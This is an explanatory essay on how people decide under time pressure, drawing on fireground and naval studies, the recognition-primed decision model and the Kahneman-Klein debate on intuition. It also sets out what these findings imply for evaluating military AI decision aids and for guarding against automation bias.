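# Human decision-making under time pressure in naturalistic and military settings, and what it predicts about AI decision aids

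## Decisions against the clock and how they are studied

Research on decision-making under time pressure examines how people make decisions when they have only seconds or minutes and a mistake could have serious consequences. Time pressure means having less time than a person would otherwise take to decide. Psychologists have studied fire commanders, pilots, intensive-care nurses, naval officers and army planners at work, and have tested ordinary volunteers on timed tasks in laboratories. Armed forces paid for much of this research. They are now also adopting decision aids, which are software tools, often built on artificial intelligence (AI), that sort data, recommend an answer or draft plans for someone in a hurry. Whether such an aid speeds up human judgment or makes it worse depends partly on how people decide without one.

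### An aircraft to identify

An air-defence officer on a warship has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile before it comes close enough to strike. On the night of 21 December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg got this wrong. His ship was in the Red Sea, guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, and the carrier's own jets were returning to it. Gettysburg fired two missiles at the jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

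The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the data link that shares aircraft positions between units had been dropping out for days, and the sailors on watch did not know that the electronic system for telling friend from foe was not working. The crew had also reduced radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the launches. Some on board believed that every friendly aircraft had already returned.

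Navy investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness, the standard term for knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. They put most of the blame on him, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Time pressure was one cause among several. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses the lack of joint training, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

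### Time available and time required

How hard the clock presses depends on two quantities. Events outside fix the time available, such as the speed of an aircraft or the spread of a fire. The time required depends on the person, the task and the tools. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, a study in simulated air traffic control, treated time pressure as the ratio between them:

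time pressure = time required ÷ time available

In that model, the ratio determines both how heavy the workload feels to operators and how well they perform. When the ratio is above 1, the operator must leave something out or miss the deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has funded similar work on estimating the probability that an operator will need more time than the plant allows.

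The time required for a decision has four parts: gathering data, understanding them, choosing, and checking any advice. On a cruiser, gathering means reading the radar and listening for transponder replies and radio calls. Understanding means working out that a contact descending towards the carrier could be a returning jet. Choosing means deciding whether to fire, hold or ask. The NRC's method for analysing human error similarly divides the task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Checking advice is listed separately here because it is needed only when another person or a machine has already offered an answer, so a decision aid adds to checking time.

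Suppose an officer needs 70 seconds to gather data, 60 to understand them and 20 to choose, for a total of 150. An aid that proposes an identification cuts gathering to 40 seconds and choosing to 10, but checking the proposal properly takes 50, so the decision now takes 160 seconds. Without the check, it takes 110. If the officer has only 120 seconds, the easiest way to meet the deadline is to skip or shorten the check, and the aid will look fast because the officer hasn't checked its answers properly.

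Decision aids sometimes lengthen decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation from a large language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots. Those who got the most persuasive explanations took much longer to answer but were not meaningfully more accurate. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in response times, which differed widely from person to person.

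### Laboratory, field and simulator

In laboratory studies, researchers set the time limits. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people to identify the state of a system from either a digital display or a polygon whose shape carried the same kind of information. Once each person had reached a set standard, the experimenters imposed limits of 100, 50 and 25 per cent of that person's average time. Because they knew the true state of the system on every trial, they could count errors at each limit. Researchers use this method to measure the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of a person to make more errors when deciding the same kind of question faster.

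The weakness of these experiments lies in their participants and tasks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, but they are a poor guide to its size among experts such as experienced ship captains.

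This kind of dissatisfaction led to the study of naturalistic decision-making, which examines how experienced people decide in real work, with real stakes, little time and incomplete information. The US Army Research Institute began funding it in 1985, after years of disappointing attempts to base training and decision aids on the textbook procedure of listing options, scoring each one and picking the highest. Gary Klein (1997) writes in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that those early aids were brittle and helped least when problems became complex. Klein was not a neutral judge, since his own firm did much of the new research, but he notes that some of the old programme's main sponsors had also lost faith in it.

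*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the movement's founding volume, opens with a chapter by Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly that lists eight features of naturalistic settings. Problems are ill-structured, information is uncertain and keeps changing, and goals shift or compete. Decisions come in sequence, and each action produces feedback for the next. Time is short and stakes are high. Several people take part, and an organisation's rules and aims shape what they do. Nearly all of these features were present on the Gettysburg, but very few are present when a single volunteer sits at a screen and tries to press the correct key. Leaving them out can change results. Orasanu and Connolly cite research in which judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a simulation from those they recommended in court.

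Naturalistic researchers rely mostly on interviews. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* is based on interviews with 31 experienced personnel about the air-defence system that ships like Gettysburg carry. Interviewers took them back through real incidents and asked what each had noticed and inferred. The interviews yielded 14 incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what the situation was. A laboratory task that gives participants a tidy description of the situation could not have revealed that proportion. The best-known work of this kind, on fire commanders, rests on similar interviews.

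Interviews depend on memory, though, and Klein concedes that people may distort their explanations. Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist who wrote a critical chapter for the volume edited by Klein and colleagues, argued that a commander who recalls thinking of only one option may have weighed and dismissed others too quickly to notice. His second objection, that the naturalistic researchers had no definition of an error, is harder to answer. Klein holds that these tasks have no right answer, so the strategies of experts serve as the standard. That standard is workable for training novices, but researchers cannot use it to judge whether the experts are any good, and it gives no baseline for testing a machine.

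Doherty saw more promise in simulations and field experiments, and the US Navy built a programme around them. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, studied teams in a mock-up of a cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship. Kowalski describes the laboratory as a six-station test-bed that reproduced the centre's workstations. In a simulator, researchers can put serving officers in front of familiar screens, set the pace with a script, and know whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner. This lets them count errors without replacing experts with novices. However, nobody in a simulator can die, and officers expect trouble there more than they would on an ordinary watch. Serving officers are also scarce, which tends to keep samples small. For questions about military decision aids, good simulator studies still deserve more weight than interviews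 or crowd-worker experiments.

### Three kinds of aid and two opposite errors

Military writers use "decision-support system" for almost any software that helps a commander, but these systems differ in what they leave the human to do. An information aid, such as the data link on the Gettysburg, selects, combines or displays data and leaves the answer to the human. A recommending aid proposes an answer, such as "hostile", which the human may accept or reject. An option-generating aid produces several candidate plans for the human to choose from. The army calls each of these a course of action, which specifies who does what, where and when. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a current research project of this type at the US Army Cyber Institute, intended to let commanders generate and explore courses of action during live operations.

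The categories describe functions, and one product can perform more than one. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is an information aid when it merges data from many sensors, but it is also a recommending aid when it marks an object as a probable target. An aid's function affects which of the four parts of decision time it shortens. An information aid mainly shortens gathering and perhaps understanding. A recommending aid can shorten everything up to the choice, but the human then has to check the recommendation. With an option-generating aid, the human has several plans to check and must also consider whether a better one is missing.

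Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the usual terms for these, errors of commission and errors of omission. The Gettysburg incident had elements of an error of omission. The jets were tagged "unknown" when they should have been tagged "friendly", and a crew that believed its identification equipment was working had less reason to question the missing label.

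Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right and there is good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane. Correcting one error can make the other more likely, since an officer who has learned from the Gettysburg to distrust the screen may do worse in a situation like the Vincennes's. Officers need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and a general attitude of trust or suspicion does not give them that ability.

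### Three measurements

Evaluations of any aid should therefore measure how much time it saves, how accurate people are when it is right, and how accurate they are when it is wrong. Claims about fielded systems often concern the time saved. Kahn and colleagues relay reports that in the war against Iran, Maven brought information to senior American commanders in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. That is a large saving, but it does not show how often the information was wrong or how often anyone noticed.

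A single accuracy score is not enough either. If the aid is right in a proportion *p* of cases, then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong)

In a hypothetical example, officers are 80 per cent accurate alone. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, they score 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy rises to 88.5 per cent. If jamming or a broken sensor reduces the aid's accuracy to 60 per cent and the officers go on treating it as before, their accuracy falls to 69 per cent, well below their unaided score. The aid improves their accuracy only while it is right more than about 77 per cent of the time, and a crew that does not know its equipment has failed cannot tell when the aid has fallen below that level. For a fair comparison, the unaided score must come from the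 same cases, because those the aid gets wrong may be hard for people too.

The same masking appears in real data. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations made people accept the AI's prediction more often, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, which may be why overall accuracy hardly changed. A better machine does not remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

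The usual measure of this danger is the over-reliance rate, the share of the aid's wrong or inferior answers that the human accepts. When there are two possible answers, this equals 100 per cent minus the human's accuracy on cases where the aid is wrong. With more than two, the formula fails because a person can reject the aid's mistake and then make a different one. Some researchers want a finer measure, because a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. They record a first decision, show the advice and record a second decision. They can then count how often people abandon a wrong answer for the aid's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the aid's is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used some version of this procedure.

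It separates influence from coincidence well, but it is poorly suited to studying decisions under time pressure. An officer with two minutes will not normally reach a full decision, look at the machine's and then decide again, and requiring this adds time that the aid is meant to save. Studies of aids under time pressure need to measure speed and reliance together, and to present the advice in the order in which people would actually encounter it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) is one such experiment. It compared accuracy, response time and over-reliance rate between people who were under time pressure and people who were not.

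## How experienced commanders recognise a situation and act

The best-known account of how experts decide under time pressure is based on interviews with American fire commanders in 1985. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco explain that the commanders usually reported having only one option in mind. The researchers had expected them to narrow each decision to two options and compare them, and had thought this a radical idea. To explain what they found, they proposed the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert sees a situation as typical and takes the action that goes with it, without comparing options.

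### From cues to action

The commander first notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the heat of a room or the give of a roof underfoot, and matches them to a familiar type of situation. The researchers call this type a prototype and describe it as a blend of many past cases. They had expected commanders to reason from particular fires they remembered, and asked about this specifically, but a single past case played a part in only three decisions. In one of them, a billboard above a burning apartment building reminded the commander of another that had fallen off a roof, so he moved the crowd back.

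A commander who recognises the type of situation also knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what action is typical. Klein's chapter in the 1993 volume by Klein and colleagues gives the example of a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The captain saw no smoke from the front, went round to the basement and found flames climbing a laundry chute. He judged that this was a vertical shaft fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it got out of control, and the cue to watch was how far up the chute it had spread. He expected his crews to get above it in time, and the typical action was to send hoses to the lower floors.

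The expectation proved wrong when the crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The captain then saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front. He now recognised a different type of situation, a whole building on fire, and all four things changed. His goal became search and rescue. The front staircase, which had been irrelevant, was now the main escape route. He expected that the fire might spread too fast for everyone to get out, so he broke off the attack, began a search and called for more crews. Everyone escaped, but the fire gutted the building. In their notes, the researchers called the captain's first assessment incorrect because it was incomplete. It had led him to take the wrong action for several minutes, and he discovered the mistake because he had formed an expectation and events contradicted it.

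If there is time, commanders test the typical action by mental simulation, which means imagining how it would play out. If they expect it to work, they carry it out. If it almost works, they modify it, and if they cannot fix it, they move on to the next most typical action. Commanders with no time for this step take the first action that comes to mind from experience. At one car crash, an acting lieutenant found the driver trapped behind jammed doors while other firefighters shouted for the hydraulic cutters. He noticed that the posts holding up the roof were almost completely severed. He spent a few seconds imagining how his crew could push the roof aside and lift the driver out through the top, ran through the plan at least once more, and gave the order, which worked.

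The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of search satisficing, which means accepting the first workable option instead of looking for the best. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes the matching as the intuitive part of the model and the simulation as the analytical part. He argues that matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes produces a flawed option, and that full deliberation would take so long that the fire would get out of control.

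Mental simulation can screen only the options that come to mind, and only for the faults that the person thinks to imagine. Another lieutenant had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was lying face down across the metal supports of a motorway sign. In less than a minute, he considered and rejected several options, one after another. The standard rescue harness fastened from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which closes at the back with one buckle. But the manufacturer had made the belt to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slid through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A rope around her wrists would have held her, but he didn't think of it.

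### Three variants

In his 1997 survey, Klein sorts these decisions into three variants. In a simple match, the situation is familiar and the action obvious, so the decision maker takes it at once. He thinks this is probably the most common case. In the diagnostic variant, the decision maker is unsure what is happening, because something has violated an expectation or the situation was unclear from the start. They try to build a story that explains the evidence, and if several stories do, they choose the most plausible. In the evaluative variant, the decision maker understands the situation but is unsure about the action, and tests it by mental simulation. Klein's 1993 chapter divided the decisions differently and had no separate variant for diagnosis. The later division is more useful for thinking about decision aids, because a person who is unsure what is happening needs different help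 from one who is unsure what to do.

Commanders can go badly wrong when they diagnose a situation by constructing a story to explain it. In his chapter, Klein discusses an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an aircraft that turned out to be a Libyan airliner. The general was willing to believe that it was a commercial flight off course, until it seemed to prepare for a landing and then headed away to the west. He could not imagine an innocent pilot doing this, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate. The goal and the action were then obvious to him, and he ordered the plane forced down. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better decision strategy. That may be fair to the general, but he treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none.

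### The captain who ordered his crew out

In another fireground incident, a captain acted before he understood what was wrong because the fire did not behave as he expected. He had taken a hose crew into a house that showed smoke but no flames. They went through the living room, saw fire shooting up in an adjoining room and sprayed it, but the flames kept coming back. The room was unusually quiet and unusually hot, which the captain could feel because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, beneath the room where they had been working.

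According to the model, the captain gave the order because the fire did not behave as he expected. He had matched the scene to an ordinary fire on the ground floor. His goal was to put it out, so he watched the flames, had water directed at them, and expected the room to cool. In a fire of that type, heat, noise and the effect of water vary together. Here they did not, because the water was missing the main fire, and a fire below the floor could make the room hot without making it loud. The captain credited a sixth sense, but the researchers' explanation, that he was responding to the mismatch, is more useful because an instructor can teach firefighters to notice a room that is too hot and too quiet.

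However, the case fits the model only loosely. In Klein's flow chart, a violated expectation sends the decision maker back to reassess the situation and seek more information, and action follows once the situation looks familiar. The captain acted without reaching that point. He seems to have had a fallback of getting out of any fire he did not understand, and the chart has no separate place for a fallback.

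The evidence is also a memory recalled ten years after the fire, and the researchers give two versions of it. In their main text, the floor collapses within a minute of the crew leaving. In the appendix, the captain is still inside. His men have told him that a colleague is missing, although he had sent that man out for a rest. He is calling from a window for another hose when the floor of the next room falls, and he escapes by jumping out.

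### The numbers behind the model

The 26 officers in the fireground study had served for an average of 23 years, and none for less than 12. They described 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak), most of them from the past year. The researchers chose incidents that had been unusual or hard to command. Interviewers let each officer tell the whole story, then went back over it to build a timeline and ask about every point at which the officer could have acted differently. The researchers analysed 156 of these decision points, about five per incident.

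An oil-pumping-station fire, which they counted as three incidents, was so unlike the rest that they reported it separately.

| How the officers decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Comparing options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructing a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |
| Decided in under a minute | 6 | 116 | 122 |

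Matching accounts for 81 per cent of the total, and 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. (One table in the original report gives 132 decisions under a minute, but its rows then add up to 166.) Matching was even more common when lives were at stake. Officers used it at 37 of the 39 decision points where the researchers judged that someone's life was under threat, and constructed a new option at the other two.

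The pumping-station fire began when a huge storage tank ruptured in midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit, and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none had seen anything like it. They struggled for two days, spent the third only on planning, and needed a week to contain the fire. Twelve of their 22 decisions (55 per cent) involved comparing options or constructing a new one, against 17 of 134 (13 per cent) in the other incidents. The consultants the towns brought in had fought fires of this size and saw at once what to do.

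This contrast is the study's best evidence that matching depends on experience, but unfamiliarity was not the only difference. The officers at the pumping station usually decided in groups, and groups have to discuss options aloud. They also had more time. Nine of their decisions took over five minutes, and no decision in any other incident took that long. The table shows that only 12 of the study's 29 exceptions came from this fire, although *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's training firm, ShadowBox Training, attributes most of them to it.

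### Weaknesses of the interviews

One fire chief began his interview by telling Klein that he did not make decisions. Many of the officers felt the same, so the researchers had to infer most of the decision points. When an officer could see no alternative to what he had done, they asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. The 81 per cent figure therefore depends on which moments the researchers chose to count and on how a decision is defined. They first defined it as choosing between two or more options, which would exclude most of the decisions in their own table. By 2008 Klein had defined it as committing to a course of action where plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never thinks of them. That definition is sensible for studying expertise, but it makes single-option decisions easier to find.

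The times are rough because they came from memory and the researchers recorded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. More importantly, they leave out the time the officer spent sizing up the situation. The study measured mainly choosing, which is one of the four parts of decision time. It shows that experts choose quickly once they understand a situation, but provides little evidence about how long they take to understand it.

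Sorting the decisions into types also took judgement, and nobody formally measured whether two coders would sort them the same way. Coding one incident took three to seven hours, so the team settled for reading and criticising each other's work. As a result, some of the report's figures appear to disagree. The text gives 16 decisions in which an officer weighed one option against another, while the tables give 18. The difference is too small to change the main finding.

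More importantly, the researchers did not score whether the decisions were right. They noticed errors of judgement in some incidents but set them aside, because they wanted to know how officers decide. The study is therefore evidence of how common matching is among veterans, but not of how often it succeeds.

Two features of the study's design strengthen its result, because both made the opposite result more likely. The interviewers looked first for signs that an officer had compared options, and asked about other strategies only when they found none. They also asked about difficult incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than routine ones. Even so, the researchers presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

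### Tests of the model

Recording people while they decide avoids much of the problem with memory. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes asked professional firefighters to command simulated fires and recorded what they said. They also included novices, which matters because the 1985 interviews covered only veterans and could not separate the effects of experience from the effects of the job.

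The model predicts that the first option an expert thinks of will usually be good enough. If that is false, stopping at the first option is reckless. Klein reports that he and three co-workers tested the prediction with chess. They showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and asked them to think aloud while looking for a good move. The researchers noted the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player ended up choosing it. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the moves they considered playable, which provided an independent standard.

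Only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16 per cent) had earned points, but 41 of the players' 64 first moves (64 per cent) had. Players picking legal moves at random would have found about ten. The result clearly supports the prediction, and Klein reports that Johnson and Raab replicated it in 2003. Random choice is a weak comparison, however, since any player who knows more than the rules should beat it. The 23 first moves that earned nothing, over a third of the total, may matter more. An expert who acted on every first thought would often have acted badly, so the checking step matters. The players could also see the whole board, so the experiment tests how well experts think of an action when they have complete information, which fire commanders and naval officers rarely have.

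The evidence on naval officers also comes from interviews. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe how the fireground interview developed into the Critical Decision Method, a general technique for tracing what an expert noticed and inferred at each point in a real incident. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* used this method in interviews and concluded that recognition had generated 95 per cent of the courses of action. According to Klein, captains and tactical action officers, who direct the ship's weapons, compared options less than 5 per cent of the time.

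Kaempf and colleagues found that when naval officers were working out what was happening, 87 per cent of their information handling was feature matching, which means comparing the events on the screen with events they had experienced before. Another 12 per cent was building a story to explain the events. Matching is fast, but threats and friendly aircraft can share features. A returning jet and an anti-ship missile may both be descending towards the carrier, and an officer who matches on that feature alone cannot tell them apart. Like the fireground percentages, these figures do not measure accuracy.

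Klein also cites support from flight crews in simulators, British Army officers in exercises and US Navy electronic-warfare technicians. Across studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and brigade planners, he puts the share of decisions that fit the model at between 50 and 95 per cent. Because the share varies so widely, the 80 to 90 per cent he gave for fire commanders in 2008 may not apply to a brigade headquarters.

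### When people compare options

Nearly all of this evidence is open to Doherty's objection that commanders may compare options too quickly to notice. Klein answers, in the volume by Klein and colleagues, that nobody can prove that something is not happening, so the burden of proof is on those who believe in hidden comparison. He adds that the commanders firmly denied comparing options and described another strategy that made more sense. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone can apply an analytical method in less than a minute.

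The argument about time is weaker than it looks, because short deadlines rule out formal analysis but leave room for a quick comparison of two options. In the incidents other than the pumping-station fire, officers compared options ten times, and five of those comparisons took less than a minute. None resembled the textbook scoring procedure, and officers settled them on a single consideration, usually safety or time. One commander, who had to get a man into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder over climbing the remains of the staircase because it was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak, debated whether to break into an empty house or look for the owners, and decided against breaking in because he was sensitive about the public image of firefighters. Commanders who make such comparisons without noticing would not report them. Klein's case on the burden of proof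 is stronger, because he has the consistent testimony of 26 experienced officers, while his critics offer only the possibility of unnoticed comparisons.

Klein suggests that recognition suits experienced people working with little time, shifting conditions and unclear goals. Comparing options makes more sense for novices, for people with ample time, and for anyone who must justify the choice to others, settle a conflict between priorities, find the best option or handle a lot of calculation. He cites the selection of a new type of bullet for the Denver police, where the problem was stable, nobody was in a hurry, and the choice had to satisfy both officers and citizens. Military planning often combines features of both situations, since a staff may have experienced officers and a short deadline and still have to justify its plan to a commander.

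He also argues that agonising over close calls is a waste of effort. If two options are nearly equal, it hardly matters which one a person takes, and if one is much better, the choice is easy. This holds when people can judge the options correctly. Under uncertainty, two options that look equally good can turn out very differently, so a closer look may be worth the time.

Klein and colleagues predicted from their fireground findings that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that offer options, or perform worse with them, but that aids that improve awareness of the situation would help. They had not tested this, although the US Navy later built a display on the same reasoning. The prediction fits their data on speed, because a machine that speeds up the choice would save little time if an expert chooses within seconds once the situation is clear. It fits less well with the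 rescue at the motorway sign, where the lieutenant understood the situation and lacked only the idea of using a rope.

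## When fast judgment deserves trust, and how the skill is gained or lost

Recognition lets an experienced commander act within seconds, but the fireground interviews did not establish how often the commander is right. Klein later took up that question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist whose experiments had shown that even professional statisticians make intuitive errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed.

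### Regular cues and practice with feedback

Herbert Simon viewed intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only if the environment contains cues that reliably predict what happens next, and if the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Experts can judge well without being able to name the cues they use. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they had used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

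Practice does not improve judgment when there are no reliable cues to learn. If public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it, so Kahneman and Klein would trust a nurse's hunch about an infant over a trader's hunch about a stock. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called wicked environments. His example was an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he had picked out and his hunches seemed correct.

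A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. But warfare is too broad a category, since an army does many different things and they are not equally regular. Kahneman and Klein's own idea of fractionated expertise, that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others, also supports judging tasks separately. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. An officer's rank or years of service are therefore weak evidence of skill at a given task. The same problem arises in a US Air Force trial in which officers planned outside their training.

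### Confidence and the remaining disagreements

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality. For example, three displays on a warship will agree if they all draw on the same faulty data link. They advise anyone judging a hunch to ask how regular the environment is and how the person learned its patterns, and to give little weight to how certain the person sounds.

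Kahneman and Klein did not settle how often professional intuition fails. Kahneman was thinking of people such as stock pickers and intelligence analysts, who get late and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgments, while Klein was thinking of weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Researchers in Klein's tradition also compare professionals with the best experts, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the same information. An officer who judges radar contacts better than anyone else in the fleet could therefore meet Klein's standard and still be less accurate than a simple formula.

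Kahneman and Klein disagreed most sharply about formulas. Both accepted a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical rules beat human judges 63 times, roughly tied 65 times and lost 8 times. Much of the advantage comes from consistency. In one study, a researcher fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and the formula was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician it modeled. But when professionals resisted such methods, Kahneman usually treated their resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein took it as a reason to doubt the methods. On the website Edge, Kahneman wrote that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition".

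Klein's caution is partly justified on military questions. The article's requirements for a formula include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A bank deciding on loans meets all of these requirements, while an army planning a campaign may not meet any. Weak cues are a good reason to distrust a commander's intuition, but they do not show that a machine would do better.

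### Four military tasks

Fast judgment most deserves trust in an air-defence procedure that the crew drills often. A contact's speed, height and course obey physical limits, and a crew in a simulator can work through many contacts in a day with an instructor who knows what each one was. The trust extends only to situations like the drills. Exercises contain far more attacks than an ordinary watch, so a crew may learn what a missile looks like without learning how rare missiles are. The crew of the Gettysburg had also had little time with their carrier group to learn how its jets normally returned.

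A platoon ambush also offers reasonably good cues, because terrain limits where an attacker can hide and which way a surprised platoon can move. Platoon leaders can rehearse against live opponents and learn within minutes who would have been hit. But those opponents usually belong to the same army and share its habits, so a leader's sense that ground is dangerous probably deserves more trust than their guess about what a foreign enemy intends.

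A corps-level plan directs tens of thousands of soldiers over days or weeks, and quick judgments about some of its parts deserve more trust than a quick judgment about the whole. Staff officers can learn how long a column takes to cross a bridge or how much fuel it burns, and their quick estimates may be excellent. Predicting how an enemy will respond over a week is closer to political forecasting, and Kahneman and Klein note that experienced experts made long-term political forecasts no better than newspaper readers did. Few officers ever command a corps in battle, and those who do cannot easily separate the merit of the plan from weather, luck and the enemy's mistakes. An intuitive feeling that the whole plan will work is therefore weak evidence. Kahneman and Klein both recommend a premortem, a quick check in which team members imagine that the plan has failed and take two minutes to write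 down why.

Nobody has skilled intuition about a weapon the first time they encounter it. Its cues may be regular, but no one has had the chance to learn them, and the likely mistake is to match the weapon to something familiar. Kahneman and Klein give the similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Experience still has some use, because experts are good at noticing that a situation does not fit what they know, so a veteran's sense that something is odd deserves attention even if the veteran can't explain it correctly. The captain who ordered his crew out of the house with the basement fire was right that something was wrong, though he did not know what.

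### Why armies learn slowly in peacetime

Peacetime forces seldom make the decisions that matter most, such as whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft or when to commit the last reserve. When a crew on patrol holds its fire and nothing happens, it learns little about whether it would have recognised a real attack. Exercises provide practice, but an umpire or a computer model decides who wins, so the feedback is only as good as the umpire's or modeller's beliefs about the enemy. If those beliefs are wrong, officers get better at winning exercises without necessarily getting better at fighting the real enemy.

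The range of possible missions makes this worse. In his 1997 survey for the US Army, Klein wrote that the army had once prepared mainly for a Soviet attack and now had to prepare for many kinds of war and peacekeeping. He expected commanders to be rushed into battle knowing less about the situation. If training time stays the same, adding types of missions also leaves less practice for each.

Deception can also make cues unreliable. A fire does not alter its smoke and heat to mislead the commander, but an enemy may know which cues the defenders watch and fake them. If defenders treat a steady climb along an airline route as the mark of an airliner, an attacker has a reason to fly that way, and that reason grows stronger the more they rely on the cue. Poker players become experts despite bluffing, but they play thousands of hands under fixed rules and often see the cards afterwards, whereas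 an officer may meet a particular trick only once. The same trick can also defeat software that relies on the same cues, in which case the software's agreement with the officer adds no real confirmation.

### Building the skill

Armed forces try to use training to replace the experience that people don't get in peacetime. In a tactical decision game, an officer reads a short description of a situation, has a few minutes to issue orders, and then defends them in discussion. In scenario training with expert feedback, trainees also see how their choices compare with those of experienced people. After an exercise, a unit holds an after-action review to compare what it meant to do with what happened.

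These methods give different kinds of feedback. Decision games are easy to repeat often, but the feedback is mostly opinion. Expert comparison passes on the experts' errors along with whatever skill they have. An after-action review can draw on real events if somebody recorded them accurately, but each review requires a whole exercise. ShadowBox Training, which sells scenario training, argues that such practice teaches recognition better than lessons about the theory, but its primer gives no figures for how much trainees improve.

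Medicine provides some support for the general approach. After interviewing the neonatal nurses, researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a course to teach those cues to newcomers. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but not how much it improved detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Good performance is much easier to define for a clinical procedure than for a corps plan, so the result transfers best to drilled tasks such as air defence.

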